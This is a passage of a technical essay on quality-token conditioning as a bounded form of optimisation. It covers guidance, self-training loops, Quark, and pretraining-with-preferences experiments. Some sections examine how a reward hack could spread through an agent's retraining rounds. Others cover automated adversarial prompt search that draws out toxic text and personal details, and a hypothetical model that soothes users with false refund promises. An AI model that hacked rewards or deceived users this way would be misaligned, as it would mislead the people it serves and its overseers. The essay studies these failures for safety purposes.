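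$$\hat{p}(x) \;\propto\; p(x)\left(\frac{p(x \mid \text{good})}{p(x)}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary conditioning. With exact labels, a larger γ gives the same distribution, although it is meant to make the output more like good text. The ratio in brackets is 1/q for every text that passes and 0 for every other text. Raising it to the power γ changes 1/q to 1/q^γ for every passing text, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to one cancels that change, so the result for passing texts is still p(x)/q.

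With noisy labels, a text x gets the token with a probability a(x) that can lie between 0 and 1, and the guided distribution is proportional to p(x)a(x)^γ. With the earlier 90% hit rate and 5% false-alarm rate, γ = 2 raises the share of output that is truly in the top 5% from 49% to 94%. This is equivalent to requiring two independent labels to both assign the token, but it needs only one label per text.

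Guidance also loosens the limit when the labels are noisy. In the earlier example, where the score was true quality plus equal noise, γ = 2 raises average quality from 1.46 to 2.05 standard deviations above the mean, almost as high as with exact labels. But the largest density ratio rises from 20 to about 82. A stricter threshold would need a ratio of 216 to reach the same quality, so guidance is the better choice if the model has learned a(x) accurately.

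In practice, programs apply guidance one token at a time. *Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that guiding whole sequences is difficult because rescaling their probabilities could require a sum over every possible sequence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible sequences of 100 tokens.

Token-by-token guidance is a different operation, and it changes the output even when labels are exact. In the eight sentences about waiting and leaving, "Please" has a probability of 0.3 in the base model and 0.6 under the good token, so with γ = 2 its weight is 0.3 × 2², or 1.2. "Just" goes from 0.7 to 0.4, so its weight is 0.7 × (4/7)², or about 0.23. After rescaling, "Please" has a probability of 84% and "Just" has 16%.

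| Text | Base distribution | Good token | Token-by-token guidance, γ = 2 | Density ratio with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please wait here | 10% | 40% | 56% | 5.6 |
| Just wait here | 10% | 40% | 16% | 1.6 |
| Please wait now | 5% | 20% | 28% | 5.6 |

All three sentences pass, but two now exceed the cap of 4. Guidance favors openings that usually lead to a good label, so it penalizes good text that starts like bad text. Strong guidance on a quality token might therefore make the model unlikely to write an excellent essay with a clumsy first sentence.

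Peysakhovich and Berman (2026), in *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models*, explain that the procedure approximates multiplying each token's probability by a power of the reward expected after that token if the model writes the rest without guidance. With two labels, the expected reward is the chance of a good label. Their own method handles arbitrary rewards by comparing the model's predictions under many sampled descriptions of the finished text, and they note that the approximation is better with two labels.

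The guidance experiments used a small language model that writes molecules as strings of text, with 24 reward functions. On a scale where 0 is the unguided model and 1 is the best combination of properties identified, guidance with 64 sampled descriptions averaged 0.56, and reinforcement learning averaged 0.59 after 1,000 steps. Guidance could choose only among tokens in the unguided model's 95% nucleus, because the ratio between two tiny probabilities can be enormous. A language model estimates small probabilities poorly, so unrestricted guidance could greatly amplify its learning errors.

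### Requests beyond the training data

A user might request a score of 12 when the best text in the corpus scored 10, or use a token that no training text had. Bayes' rule then requires dividing zero by zero, so the model has no correct distribution to learn. The network still outputs probabilities, but they depend on how it extrapolates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* makes the same point about agents that receive a target far above any reward in their data.

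According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users of decision transformers generally set the initial target above the highest return theoretically possible. High targets sometimes work. On the game Seaquest, Chen and colleagues could prompt their model with higher returns than any in its data, which they took as a sign that it can sometimes extrapolate.

More often, performance stops improving or collapses. In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) compared a decision transformer with a simpler network called RvS on a simulated walking robot. When most of the runs in the training data were poor, RvS got rapidly worse once the target passed a certain point, while the decision transformer held steady. They suspected that the transformer was ignoring targets it had never seen, which was possible because each target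 was a separate token. To test this, they merged the target with the description of the robot's state so that the network couldn't ignore one without the other. The modified transformer also got worse quickly on unfamiliar targets.

Diffusion models, which generate an entire object or run by gradually removing noise, show a similar peak. In a simulation in *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion* (2023), the reward at first rose almost in line with the target, then fell as the samples moved away from the data. In *Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization* (2024), a hopping robot's actual reward began to fall once the target passed 320, although the theoretical maximum was 400. Performance can therefore decline before the target becomes impossible to reach, perhaps because runs that good were rare in the training data.

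A model that ignores an impossible request is fairly safe, since it keeps writing something like its training text. If it instead departs from that text, there is no limit on the harm its output could do, and nobody can tell in advance which will happen. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* reports that GPT-3 tended to continue nonsense prompts with normal-looking text, which is weak evidence for the safer outcome.

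A two-token scheme avoids impossible scores, but some prompts, like "Please leave" in the eight-sentence corpus, still have no passing continuation. Peysakhovich and Berman saw a related failure when they asked directly for the ideal properties of a molecule. This usually worked very well, but for four of the 24 reward functions it did worse than guidance or reinforcement learning. Those rewards favored a high value of one property and a low value of another that usually rises with it, so the data contained few suitable examples. The worst score was −0.14, below the unguided model, while guidance reached about 0.6.

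Developers who use numerical scores can reject any request for a score above the highest one well represented in the training data. They can also train the model to treat excessive requests as requests for the best available data. Nguyen and colleagues did this by randomly inflating the targets on their best runs while training the network to reproduce the original actions. This, combined with giving good runs more weight, improved RvS's performance by 18% across a set of robot tasks.

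### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The limit on expected harm is calculated from the corpus that taught the model its quality token, and later training can make that corpus irrelevant. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the model on 50,000 chosen conversations and puts the good token on all of them. Once the model has fully adapted, the token means "write like these conversations". The limit is then the average harm of those conversations, multiplied by a factor of 1 because the token marks all of them. If the model has only partly adapted, it samples from something between the old target and the new one, and neither corpus's average harm is enough to set a limit.

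Reinforcement learning changes the distribution more predictably if it includes a penalty for moving away from the earlier model. In the standard version that Aboulalaâ describes, the ideal result multiplies each response's probability by an amount proportional to e^{r/β}, where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response can become more than e^{1/β} times as likely. This limit is 2.7 at β = 1 but about 22,000 at β = 0.1. If training with β = 0.1 starts from an exact quantilizer with q = 0.05 and the user supplies no prompt, a response could become up to about 440,000 times as likely as it is in the corpus.

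Without such a penalty, there is no general limit on how far the output can move. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* predicts that improving an imitative agent by ordinary reinforcement learning would make it more capable but probably ruin its safety advantages. Peysakhovich and Berman trained a model to generate molecules, using one reward function that favored heavy molecules that also resembled drugs. After 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 2.84 on a scale where 1 was supposed to be the best combination of properties. Its molecules were valid but very unlike those in the training data, and Peysakhovich and Berman could not decide whether to call this legitimate optimization or exploitation of the reward.

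They also tried alternating guidance with reinforcement learning, which was unstable. They attribute this to what the model had learned about properties becoming outdated as its usual output changed. A quality token could become outdated in the same way, because reinforcement learning changes what the model writes without scoring and labelling the new text. A developer who wants a current estimate of the harm therefore has to sample from the final model with the token, prompts and settings that its users will use.

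## One token, repeated tokens and repeated rounds of training

The factor of 1/q applies to one label on one complete text from one fixed corpus. Developers may want to put a token before every sentence, use the model in conversations, or retrain it on the best of its own output. Each of these changes the factor, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. The calculations here assume exact labels, a perfect fit and plain sampling, except where they concern real models.

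### One label for a whole text

When one label covers a whole text, the next-token multipliers cancel to leave a product of exactly 1/q for every text that passes, whatever its length, as they did for the eight sentences. Let V_i be the chance that the finished text will earn a good label, given its first i tokens. The product of the first i multipliers is V_i/q, which is at most 1/q. So at q = 0.05, no opening paragraph becomes more than 20 times as likely as it is in the corpus.

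The label's average effect on each token shrinks as the text gets longer. At q = 0.05, the label raises the log-probability of a passing text by ln 20, or about 3 nats. Over 1,000 tokens, this averages 0.003 nats per token, which multiplies a token's probability by about 1.003. Ignoring the label would raise a model's training loss by only 0.2 nats per text, averaged over good and bad texts, so training does little to teach the model what the label means.

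Robot learning has a similar problem. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) tests agents that condition on an action's advantage, or how much better the action is than typical behavior in the same situation. The agents often acted the same way whatever advantage the user requested, especially on long, difficult tasks. Replacing the true advantage labels with random ones hardly changed the direction of the training updates, on average across 20 tasks.

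### A label for every sentence

Repeating the token keeps up its influence through a long text, but the factors multiply. If a developer labels every sentence and asks for n good sentences in a row, a passing text becomes

$$\frac{1}{P(\text{all } n \text{ labels are good})}$$

times as likely as in the corpus. If the labels are independent, this is 1/qⁿ. With q = 0.05, five sentences allow a factor of 3.2 million. A lenient label also adds up over a long text. With q = 0.9, which might describe a check for badly formatted code, fifty lines allow a factor of about 194.

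Labels in real text are rarely independent, because neighboring sentences usually share an author and a subject. The table assumes that the chance of a good label depends only on the previous label.

| Share of good segments | Number of segments | Chance that a good segment follows a good one | Chance that all are good | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 5% (independent) | 0.00003% | 3.2 million |
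| 5% | 5 | 50% | 0.3% | 320 |
| 5% | 5 | 80% | 2% | 49 |
| 5% | 5 | 100% | 5% | 20 |
| 90% | 50 | 90% (independent) | 0.5% | 194 |
| 90% | 50 | 95% | 7% | 14 |
| 90% | 50 | 99% | 55% | 1.8 |
| 90% | 50 | 100% | 90% | 1.1 |

A developer can find the factor without guessing the correlation by counting how many five-sentence passages in the corpus are good throughout, at least when such passages aren't too rare. For lenient labels, the factor also has an upper limit that holds for any correlation. A share 1 − q of the segments is bad, so at most a share n(1 − q) of the n-segment passages can contain a bad one. With q = 0.99 and passages of fifty lines, at least half the passages are clean, so the factor is at most 2.

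Inserting the tokens one at a time differs slightly from conditioning on all the labels being good. Suppose that half of all two-sentence passages open with a plain statement and half with a boast, and that both openings are labeled good. The second sentence is good 90% of the time after a statement and 10% of the time after a boast. Half of all passages are then good throughout, so conditioning on both labels at once would make each of those passages twice as likely. But if the program inserts one token before each sentence, the model still opens with a boast half the time, because the first token applies only to the first sentence. The model then follows the boast with a good sentence because of the second token, so good passages that open with a boast become ten times as likely.

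These large factors matter only for harms that depend on a combination of sentences. With independent labels and q = 0.05, any single sentence is still at most 20 times as likely. If each sentence has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful, the expected number of harmful sentences in a five-sentence passage rises from 5 in 100,000 to at most 100 in 100,000. Taylor analyzed this kind of case, in which the harms from a series of independent choices add up.

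The factor of 3.2 million applies to text such as a set of dangerous instructions that needs all five steps. If each step appears in its place once in 1,000 times, and all five steps pass, the chance of the complete instructions rises from 1 in a quadrillion to about 3 in a billion. This chance is still tiny, but it would be much larger if the steps tended to occur together in the corpus.

A reader of *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* made the same point about agents. Actions that each look human can add up to a long-term plan unlike anything a human would do. This matters for current robotics. *ROVE* (2026) describes a method that labels each short sequence of a robot's actions as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold. If each sequence independently had a 30% chance of passing, sampling ten in a row under the positive label could make a particular series of actions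 about 170,000 times as likely. The method uses guidance rather than plain sampling, so the actual factor may differ.

### Conversations

When a single label covers a whole conversation, the multipliers no longer cancel, because the token doesn't change how the user replies. If the user replies once between two of the model's turns, a passing conversation becomes

$$\frac{1}{q} \times \frac{V_{\text{before the reply}}}{V_{\text{after the reply}}}$$

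times as likely as in the corpus. This is more than 1/q whenever the reply makes a good label less likely.

Suppose half the conversations in a corpus open with an offer of help and half with a sales pitch. 10% of the offers lead to a good label and none of the sales pitches do, so q is 0.05. Nine in ten users answer the offer politely, and 11% of those conversations get a good label. The other users answer angrily, and only 1% of their conversations get one.

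Under the token, the model always opens with an offer, which doubles that opening's probability. In the fully conditioned distribution, only 1% of users would then reply angrily, instead of 10%. The multipliers for a passing conversation with an angry user would be 2, 0.1 and 100, which multiply to the usual 20. But real users still reply angrily 10% of the time, so the middle multiplier is 1 and the passing conversation becomes 200 times as likely.

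This can break the limit on harm. Suppose the final turn calms the user with a false promise of a refund in 1 in 50 of the passing conversations with angry users, and nowhere else. In the corpus, the rate is 1 in 100,000 conversations. The limit calculated from q would be 1 in 5,000, but the actual rate under the token is 1 in 500.

Learning errors also become harder to judge. Russo bounds how far an imperfect model's success rate can be from the ideal one. The bound depends on the model's excess training loss and on a factor for the mismatch between the situations in successful recordings and those the trained model meets. For a model writing alone, this factor is 1, so an excess loss of 0.02 nats per text changes the success rate by at most ten percentage points. In the example with angry users, only 1% of the good conversations contain an angry reply, compared with 10% of real ones. The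 model therefore gets little practice under the token with angry replies, which it will often face.

A developer can avoid relying on cooperative users by comparing each of the model's turns only with other replies to the same message. Each turn then has its own label, so the factors multiply as they do for sentences. Keeping the better half of replies allows a factor of 2 at each turn, or 1,024 after ten turns.

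### Quark's rounds of sampling and training

So far, the base distribution has stayed fixed. It changes when developers retrain a model on its own best output, as Lu and colleagues did with Quark in 2022. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The original model writes a continuation for each of a set of prompts. The program scores every continuation and stores it in a data pool.
2. **Sort.** The program ranks the whole pool by score, divides it into K equal groups and gives each group a token.
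3. **Train.** The model learns to predict the continuations in each group after the prompt and the group's token. A penalty based on KL divergence discourages it from moving away from the original model.
4. **Resample.** The model writes new continuations under the top group's token. The program scores them, adds them to the pool and returns to step 2.

Because the ranking covers the whole pool, the standard for the top token can change as the pool grows. A continuation can start in the top group and drop out as better ones are added. The pool also keeps early samples from the original model, although their share shrinks every round.

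The penalty cannot replace a cap on the density ratio. Like the divergence in ordinary training, it penalizes a model far more for leaving out likely text than for adding unlikely text. For example, moving 10% of the probability at one position to a token that the original model gave a one-in-a-billion chance makes that token 100 million times as likely, but adds only about 0.1 nats to the penalty.

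Lu and colleagues compared Quark with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a leading reinforcement learning method. Both methods started from GPT-2, which was already a small and old model by the standards of 2022.

| Task | Measure | GPT-2 | PPO | Quark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less toxic text, web prompts | Prompts with a toxic continuation among 25 | 52.0% | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| Less toxic text, story prompts | Prompts with a toxic continuation among 25 | 61.0% | 4.8% | 1.8% |
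| Positive text after negative prompts | Positive continuations | 0% | 43.1% | 46.6% |
| Negative text after positive prompts | Positive continuations | 99.1% | 32.2% | 27.5% |

In the toxicity tests, the same classifier scored the text in both training and evaluation, so human judgments are a useful check. On the web prompts, raters found Quark less toxic than GPT-2 in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. Compared with PPO, they found it less toxic in 12% and more toxic in 12%. Readers may therefore not notice Quark's small advantage over PPO in the classifier's scores.

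On a third task, reducing repetition, Quark was weaker than a specialized method called unlikelihood training. A measure of varied phrasing rose from 0.04 to 0.35 with Quark and to 0.61 with unlikelihood training. Combining the two methods raised it to 0.67, and people rated the combined model's text much higher than text from either method alone.

One of Lu and colleagues' side experiments comes close to testing an ordinary quantilizer. They always sampled from the original model instead of resampling under the top token, so the top group was roughly the least toxic fifth of the original model's text. On their validation prompts, 18.3% had a toxic continuation, compared with 3.5% for the full algorithm. The original model's rate was 52% on a different set of prompts, but the gap is large enough to suggest that selecting once provides much of the benefit.

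An exact quantilizer would have done better than 18.3%, because toxic text should almost never reach the least toxic fifth. The model probably learned the token imperfectly, and the penalty pulled it back towards its original output. Some prompts may also have had almost no continuations in the top group, leaving the model with few examples to learn from.

Training on the top group alone reduced toxicity further, to 1.4%, but the text became much less varied and less fluent. The ratio of distinct two-word phrases to text length fell from 0.79 to 0.43. Lu and colleagues suspected that the model had overfit to the best samples. These results are some evidence for keeping the lower-scoring text and labelling it.

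### How the density ratio grows over rounds

As another reader of *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* pointed out, training a model on its own unselected samples changes nothing on average, so any improvement comes from the rewards. If the threshold stays fixed, an ideal model stops improving after the first round, because everything it writes under the good token already meets it.

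The density ratio keeps growing if the threshold rises each round to keep only the top share q of the model's latest output. After t rounds of training only on those samples, the model writes from the top share qᵗ of the original distribution, and the ratio is 1/qᵗ. Five rounds at q = 0.05 allow a factor of 3.2 million, the same as five independent sentences.

Keeping some original data slows this growth. Let m be the fraction of each round's training data that comes from the original corpus, and let R be the largest density ratio of the whole training mixture relative to that corpus. Selection multiplies R by at most 1/q, so

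$$R_{\text{next}} \le m + (1-m)\,\frac{R}{q}$$

If q is greater than 1 − m, the multiplier (1 − m)/q is below 1, and R can't exceed

$$R_{\max} = \frac{m}{1 - (1-m)/q}$$

With m = 0.9 and q = 0.2, R stays below 1.8. Sampling under the good token multiplies this by another 1/q, for a ceiling of 9. The ceiling is 5 after the first round alone, so further rounds less than double it, however many there are.

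If q is smaller than 1 − m, keeping original data doesn't prevent collapse. With m = 0.9 and q = 0.05, the highest-scoring text roughly doubles its share every round. A text that began at one in a billion would fill the top 5% after about 25 rounds, if the model wrote it at least once along the way. The model would then write only that text under the good token, even though 90% of its training data still came from the original corpus.

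The table gives the largest density ratio under the good token. In the growing pool, which corresponds to Quark without its penalty, every round adds the same number of samples.

| Round of training | Latest samples only, q = 0.2 | Growing pool, q = 0.2 | 90% original data, q = 0.2 | 90% original data, q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 | 25 | 15 | 7 | 58 |
| 3 | 125 | 35 | 8 | 134 |
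| 5 | 3,125 | 126 | 8.8 | 590 |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 1,001 | 9.0 | 19,400 |

With a growing pool, the factor rises much more slowly, as a power of the number of rounds instead of exponentially. It still has no upper limit, because the original samples make up a smaller and smaller share of the pool.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved similar results for a softer kind of selection, in which a person picks one of K samples and is more likely to pick a better one. One round can multiply a sample's probability by at most K, so K corresponds to 1/q. They showed that a model trained only on the picked samples converges to the highest-reward part of its original distribution. If the share of original data is more than 1 − 1/K, the model's KL divergence from the original distribution stays bounded.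 With 90% original data and K = 5, their bound is ln 1.8, which matches the mixture's ceiling of 1.8.

Under the same condition, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) proved in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* that the model settles on a single final distribution, whatever its starting point, even when raters disagree with one another. With 90% original data and K = 5, the model's distance from that distribution at least halves every round. Small changes in the raters' preferences then have only a limited effect on the result, but can change it drastically if there is no original data. They leave open whether the process settles at all with less original data than the condition requires.

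Ferbach and colleagues also tried repeated selection on an image generator trained on small pictures in ten categories. Each round, they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that an image showed an airplane, the generator eventually produced only airplanes. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in any category, the categories still became steadily more uneven. Training on a mix of two parts original images to one part selected images kept the categories roughly balanced, while the average reward rose and then levelled off. Selecting by a score that seems neutral can therefore remove variety over several rounds, even if one round has little effect.

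These rounds can happen without any developer planning them. Midjourney, an image generator, shows its users four pictures per request, and the public dataset JourneyDB collects the ones users chose to enlarge. A model trained on these pictures learns to favor the kinds of pictures users chose. If every generation of models were trained on a mixture of original pictures and chosen ones, the formula would limit the density ratio only when the chosen pictures made up less than a quarter of the data.

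Malicious users could also do the selecting, and *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) examines whether original data can protect a model from them. The ceiling doesn't depend on who selects or why, because its derivation uses only the share of samples kept. With m = 0.9 and q = 0.2, malicious users could not make any text more than 9 times as likely under the good token, though they could choose which texts reached that limit.

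Shortening the rounds turns repeated conditioning into ordinary reinforcement learning. Russo proves that if an algorithm draws fresh samples after every training step, each step goes in the same direction as a step of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. With many steps per round, the model approaches the distribution of successful samples from the start of that round. That distribution gives any text at most 1/q times the probability the model gave it when the round began, but there is no such limit relative to the original corpus.

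### How quickly a reward hack spreads

The online generative modeling in Marks's post also works in rounds. An agent trained on human attempts adds its own attempts to the training data and conditions on the top 5% of rewards so far. Marks suggested keeping a fixed proportion of human data, such as 50%, so that the agent would not drift too far from human behavior. At q = 0.05, however, 50% only slows the drift, because the largest density ratio can still grow about tenfold per round. Capping that ratio requires more than 95% human data. With 99%, the density ratio under the good token never exceeds 25.

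Marks expected new behaviors to spread slowly enough for people to notice and correct them. One reader disagreed, arguing that a single success might change the agent's strategy if it stumbled on a reward hack, a way of earning a huge reward without doing the task properly. The reader compared this to a mouse that finds food in a new arm of a maze and goes straight there next time.

Marks replied with an example in which an agent with a memory of 10,000 attempts discovers a hack in one of them. The top 5% contains 500 attempts, and only one of them uses the hack. An agent that always used the hack would predict the other 499 very badly, so training should raise the hack's probability only slightly.

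The reader answered that one very large reward would change the model's beliefs about which rewards are possible. If past rewards averaged 100 and the hack earned 10,000, the model might conclude that the top 5% lay far above anything it had aimed for and immediately switch to the hack. Marks responded that the program, not the model, calculates the target from the stored attempts. The model learns to imitate attempts that earned the requested reward and does not plan how to obtain it.

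For an ideal model, Marks is right that the hack's share of the output is 1 in 500, or 0.2%, after the first retraining. But the later rounds matter more, and their results depend on how much human data remains. The table assumes that the memory always holds 10,000 attempts, that the human data contains no hacks, and that the agent's latest attempts fill the rest of the memory before each retraining.

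| Human share of memory | Hacks after the first retraining | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 4% | 80% | 100% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 2% | 20% | 100% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 96% | 0.2% | 0.16% | 0.13% | 0.10% |

The hack becomes (1 − m)/q times as common each round, so the condition for a bounded density ratio also determines whether the hack spreads or dies out. If half the data came from humans, people would have three retrainings to catch it. That could be plenty of time if they review the agent's attempts before each retraining, but very little if retraining is automatic.

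The reader's objection still matters for real models, which might generalize from one striking example in ways that an ideal imitator would not. Marks proposed experiments to test this. One would use the video game Q*bert, which has a known exploit for unlimited points, and measure how long an agent takes to discover the exploit and how abruptly it starts using it.

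## What pretraining experiments with quality tokens measured

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) reports the fullest measurements of a two-token scheme. Korbak and colleagues trained models with the 124-million-parameter design of the smallest GPT-2 on 3.32 billion tokens each. Current models are many times larger, and later studies have tried related labels on models of up to 12 billion parameters.

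### The 2023 experiment

For toxicity and personal details, the training text was 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text. For Python style it was 1.5 million code files. Korbak and colleagues compared standard training with conditional training and four other ways of using the scores:

- Filtering drops low-scoring documents.
- Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the tokens in low-scoring segments.
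- Reward-weighted regression gives each segment a weight in training that grows exponentially with its score.
- Advantage-weighted regression does the same after subtracting the score that the model expected.

They then drew 4,096 unprompted texts of 10 to 128 tokens from each model and scored them with the same programs that had scored the corpus. The average probability of toxicity was 0.0141 with standard training and 0.0011 under the good token, where it was still falling when training ended. Conditional training also did best at avoiding personal details, but filtering scored better on Python style.

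To check that cleaner output did not come from a worse model, they estimated the KL divergence from GPT-3 to each model, using 4,096 samples of GPT-3's own text. For code, they instead used samples from Codex, a 12-billion-parameter programming model. On toxicity, conditional training had both the cleanest output and the smallest divergence of the five methods. On the other two tasks, no method did better than conditional training on both measures. Filtering, which came closest to it in clean output, had the largest divergence on those two tasks.

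This measure is poorly suited to evaluating a quantilizer. If 95% of GPT-3's sentences would carry the bad token, an exact quantilizer gives them zero probability, and the divergence is infinite. A real network never outputs an exact zero, and its score improves as it leaves more probability on text that the token should exclude. Korbak and colleagues used the same measure to help choose their thresholds, which favored models that followed the token somewhat loosely.

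Tests of ability avoid this problem. The table shows average scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, after further training on each task.

| Training method | Toxicity models | Personal-details models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
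| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

The conditionally trained model scored within a point of the standard model on both tasks and predicted the last word of a passage slightly more accurately. Its output used a somewhat narrower range of words but wasn't noticeably more repetitive. Selecting for quality should reduce variety somewhat, since the token rules out most of the corpus.

### How close the set-up came to an exact quantilizer

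A co-author later said that about 5% of sentences in the toxicity experiment, the safest ones, received the good token, so q was about 0.05. In the other two tasks, q was the clean share of the corpus.

The toxicity threshold gives a rough check on how well the model followed the token. A sentence got the good token if its probability of toxicity was at most 0.00056. An exact quantilizer writing single sentences could average no more than that, but the measured average was 0.0011, about twice as high. The excess is only about 0.0005, and a few highly toxic texts among the 4,096 could account for all of it.

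Part of the excess may come from the classifier scoring the corpus one sentence at a time but each sample as a whole. Imperfect learning is another likely cause.

In the toxicity tests, only the first sentence followed a good token. During training, a random 1% of sentences had no token, so a sentence without one could be of any quality. An ideal model would therefore draw its first sentence from the top share and each later one from the ordinary distribution of text that follows such a sentence. The later sentences would stay nontoxic only because nontoxic sentences tend to appear near each other. In real models, the token's effect probably lasts longer than this, but the experiment doesn't measure how long.

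For Python, every new line could have its own good token, so the density ratios of successive lines could multiply.

Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9 also removed the 1/q cap on how many times more likely any one text could become. Korbak and colleagues used the same settings for every model, so the comparison between models is fair, but plain sampling would not give the same rates of 0.0141 and 0.0011.

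### What the toxicity result can show

If we use the standard model's average toxicity as an estimate of the corpus's, the limit on expected toxicity at q = 0.05 is 0.0141/0.05, or 0.282. That limit allows a twentyfold rise. Average toxicity instead fell to about a thirteenth of the standard model's, which is consistent with the limit but hardly tests it.

Toxicity fell because Korbak and colleagues selected text by the same score they then measured, and text chosen for low toxicity naturally has very little of it. In the earlier formula, the multiplier f/q was 0.078, as if the labelled 5% of the text contained only 0.4% of the toxicity. The experiment does show that a small model can learn what the token means and generate text accordingly when given it, which the derivation assumed.

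The measured score can't show what happens to harms that the classifier misses. If it misses coded insults, they could become up to 20 times as common under the token without changing the score. Korbak and colleagues could have looked for one such effect with little extra work. They trained the toxicity and personal-details models on the same kind of text and had a detector for each problem, but they scored each model only on its own task. Running the personal-details detector on the toxicity model's output would have measured a harm that wasn't used to label its training data.

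That test could also check the quantilizer reading. Suppose 2% of all sentences contain a person's name, and 1% of those labelled good do. An ideal model writing single sentences under the good token would include a name 1% of the time. A developer can make this prediction before training by counting the names in the corpus.

The code experiment also tested whether the models' programs worked, which the style score didn't measure. Models trained to write tidy Python solved fewer programming problems than the standard model on HumanEval, which runs the code to check it. Filtering was the only method that closed the gap, and it did so only when the models had 100 attempts at each problem. A line can follow the style guide perfectly and still be wrong, so a token for style doesn't necessarily select for working code.

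### Adversarial prompts

Korbak and colleagues also used another language model, InstructGPT, to search for prompts that would draw out bad text. In each of ten rounds, InstructGPT received four prompts from a pool, chosen with a preference for the most successful, and wrote 20 new ones. Each prompt's score was an average over 512 replies.

Averaged over the whole pool of prompts, replies under the good token still scored up to ten times lower than the standard model's for toxicity and personal details. But their scores rose with every round without clearly leveling off, and the results were less favorable on the worst single prompts.

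| Average score of replies to the worst prompt found | Standard training | Conditional training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of toxicity | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Personal details per character | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| Style violations per character | 0.41 | 0.71 |

On two of the three tasks, the search found a worse prompt for the conditional model than for the standard one. The code figures are hard to interpret because they cover both the prompt and the reply, and the prompt itself was full of violations. The personal-details prompt was a list of five email addresses. Nearly every natural continuation of such a list contains personal details, so the good token has almost no clean continuations to select from. This prompt is a real counterpart to "Please leave" in the eight-sentence corpus, where no continuation passed.

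The single worst prompt found by a random search is weak evidence about which model is safer, but good evidence that a model's good average score without a prompt is a poor guide to what a determined user can obtain. For example, unlikelihood training was by far the most robust method for toxicity, where its worst prompt scored only 0.008, but the least robust for personal details.

### Labels from the start or only at the end

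Most developers adjust a model's behavior after pretraining. To compare this with using scores throughout pretraining, Korbak and colleagues took standard models that had completed 50% or 90% of their training and introduced the scores for the remainder. The model trained conditionally from the start produced 0.0013 personal details per character. The best late-starting models produced 0.0018 when the scores covered the second half of training and 0.0023 when they covered only the last tenth. Late-starting models were also easier to attack, with one round of adversarial prompting as effective at eliciting personal details from them as ten rounds were from the model that had seen scores throughout.

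Korbak and colleagues conclude that learning good behavior from the beginning works better than learning bad behavior and then unlearning it. The difference in the amount of labelled text is an equally plausible explanation. At a top share of 5%, the full run contains roughly 166 million tokens of text marked good, and the last tenth contains about 17 million. A model that has seen a tenth as many examples of the good token should follow it less reliably, even if it has nothing to unlearn.

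They also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty for the late stage but left it out because its results were uncompetitive. The comparison therefore doesn't cover the method developers most often used at the time.

### Tags for unsafe text

In the best-known successor, *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on text in which a special tag marked unsafe text rather than high-quality text. A language model and a smaller classifier each scored the safety of the training text from 0 to 5, and the higher score counted. They added the tag only to unsafe text, at random positions making up 5% of its length.

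The tag helps at generation time because the model's probability of writing it next estimates how likely the current text is to be unsafe. A search procedure called SafeBeam extends several candidate texts one token at a time, discards the half with the highest tag probability, and keeps the most likely of the rest. The quantilizer's limit on harm doesn't apply to SafeBeam, because it discards half of the candidates at every step even if all of them are harmless, and it ends with the most likely text it has found instead of sampling from a top share.

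Maini and colleagues measured attack success, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. The table shows the rates after safety training followed by ordinary training on school mathematics, which tends to weaken the effects of safety training.

| Pretraining data | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 38.8% |
| Only text with a safety score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe text plus rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
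| The same plus refusals of harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same plus lessons on ethics | 20.0% |
| The same plus the unsafe tag, with SafeBeam | 8.4% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly easier to attack. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. This is a reason to label bad text instead of deleting it, but the experiment tested refusals after two further rounds of training, which is very different from sampling under a token.

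The tag and SafeBeam together account for the drop from 20.0% to 8.4%. Most of the total fall from 38.8% to 8.4% came from new text, including about 100 billion tokens of rewritten material, so the total does not measure the tag's effect.

Attacks succeeded about 30% of the time against a model that first saw the tag after standard pretraining, and about 8% of the time against the model that had seen it from the start. This agrees with the 2023 result on late labels. But the second model had also trained on the rewritten text, refusals and lessons, so the timing of the tag may explain only part of the gap.

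In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the tags and the new safety text at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. Until then, each model saw only safe text. The models that saw tags from the start were generally the safest with SafeBeam, but a later start often worked better with ordinary sampling, which doesn't use the tag.

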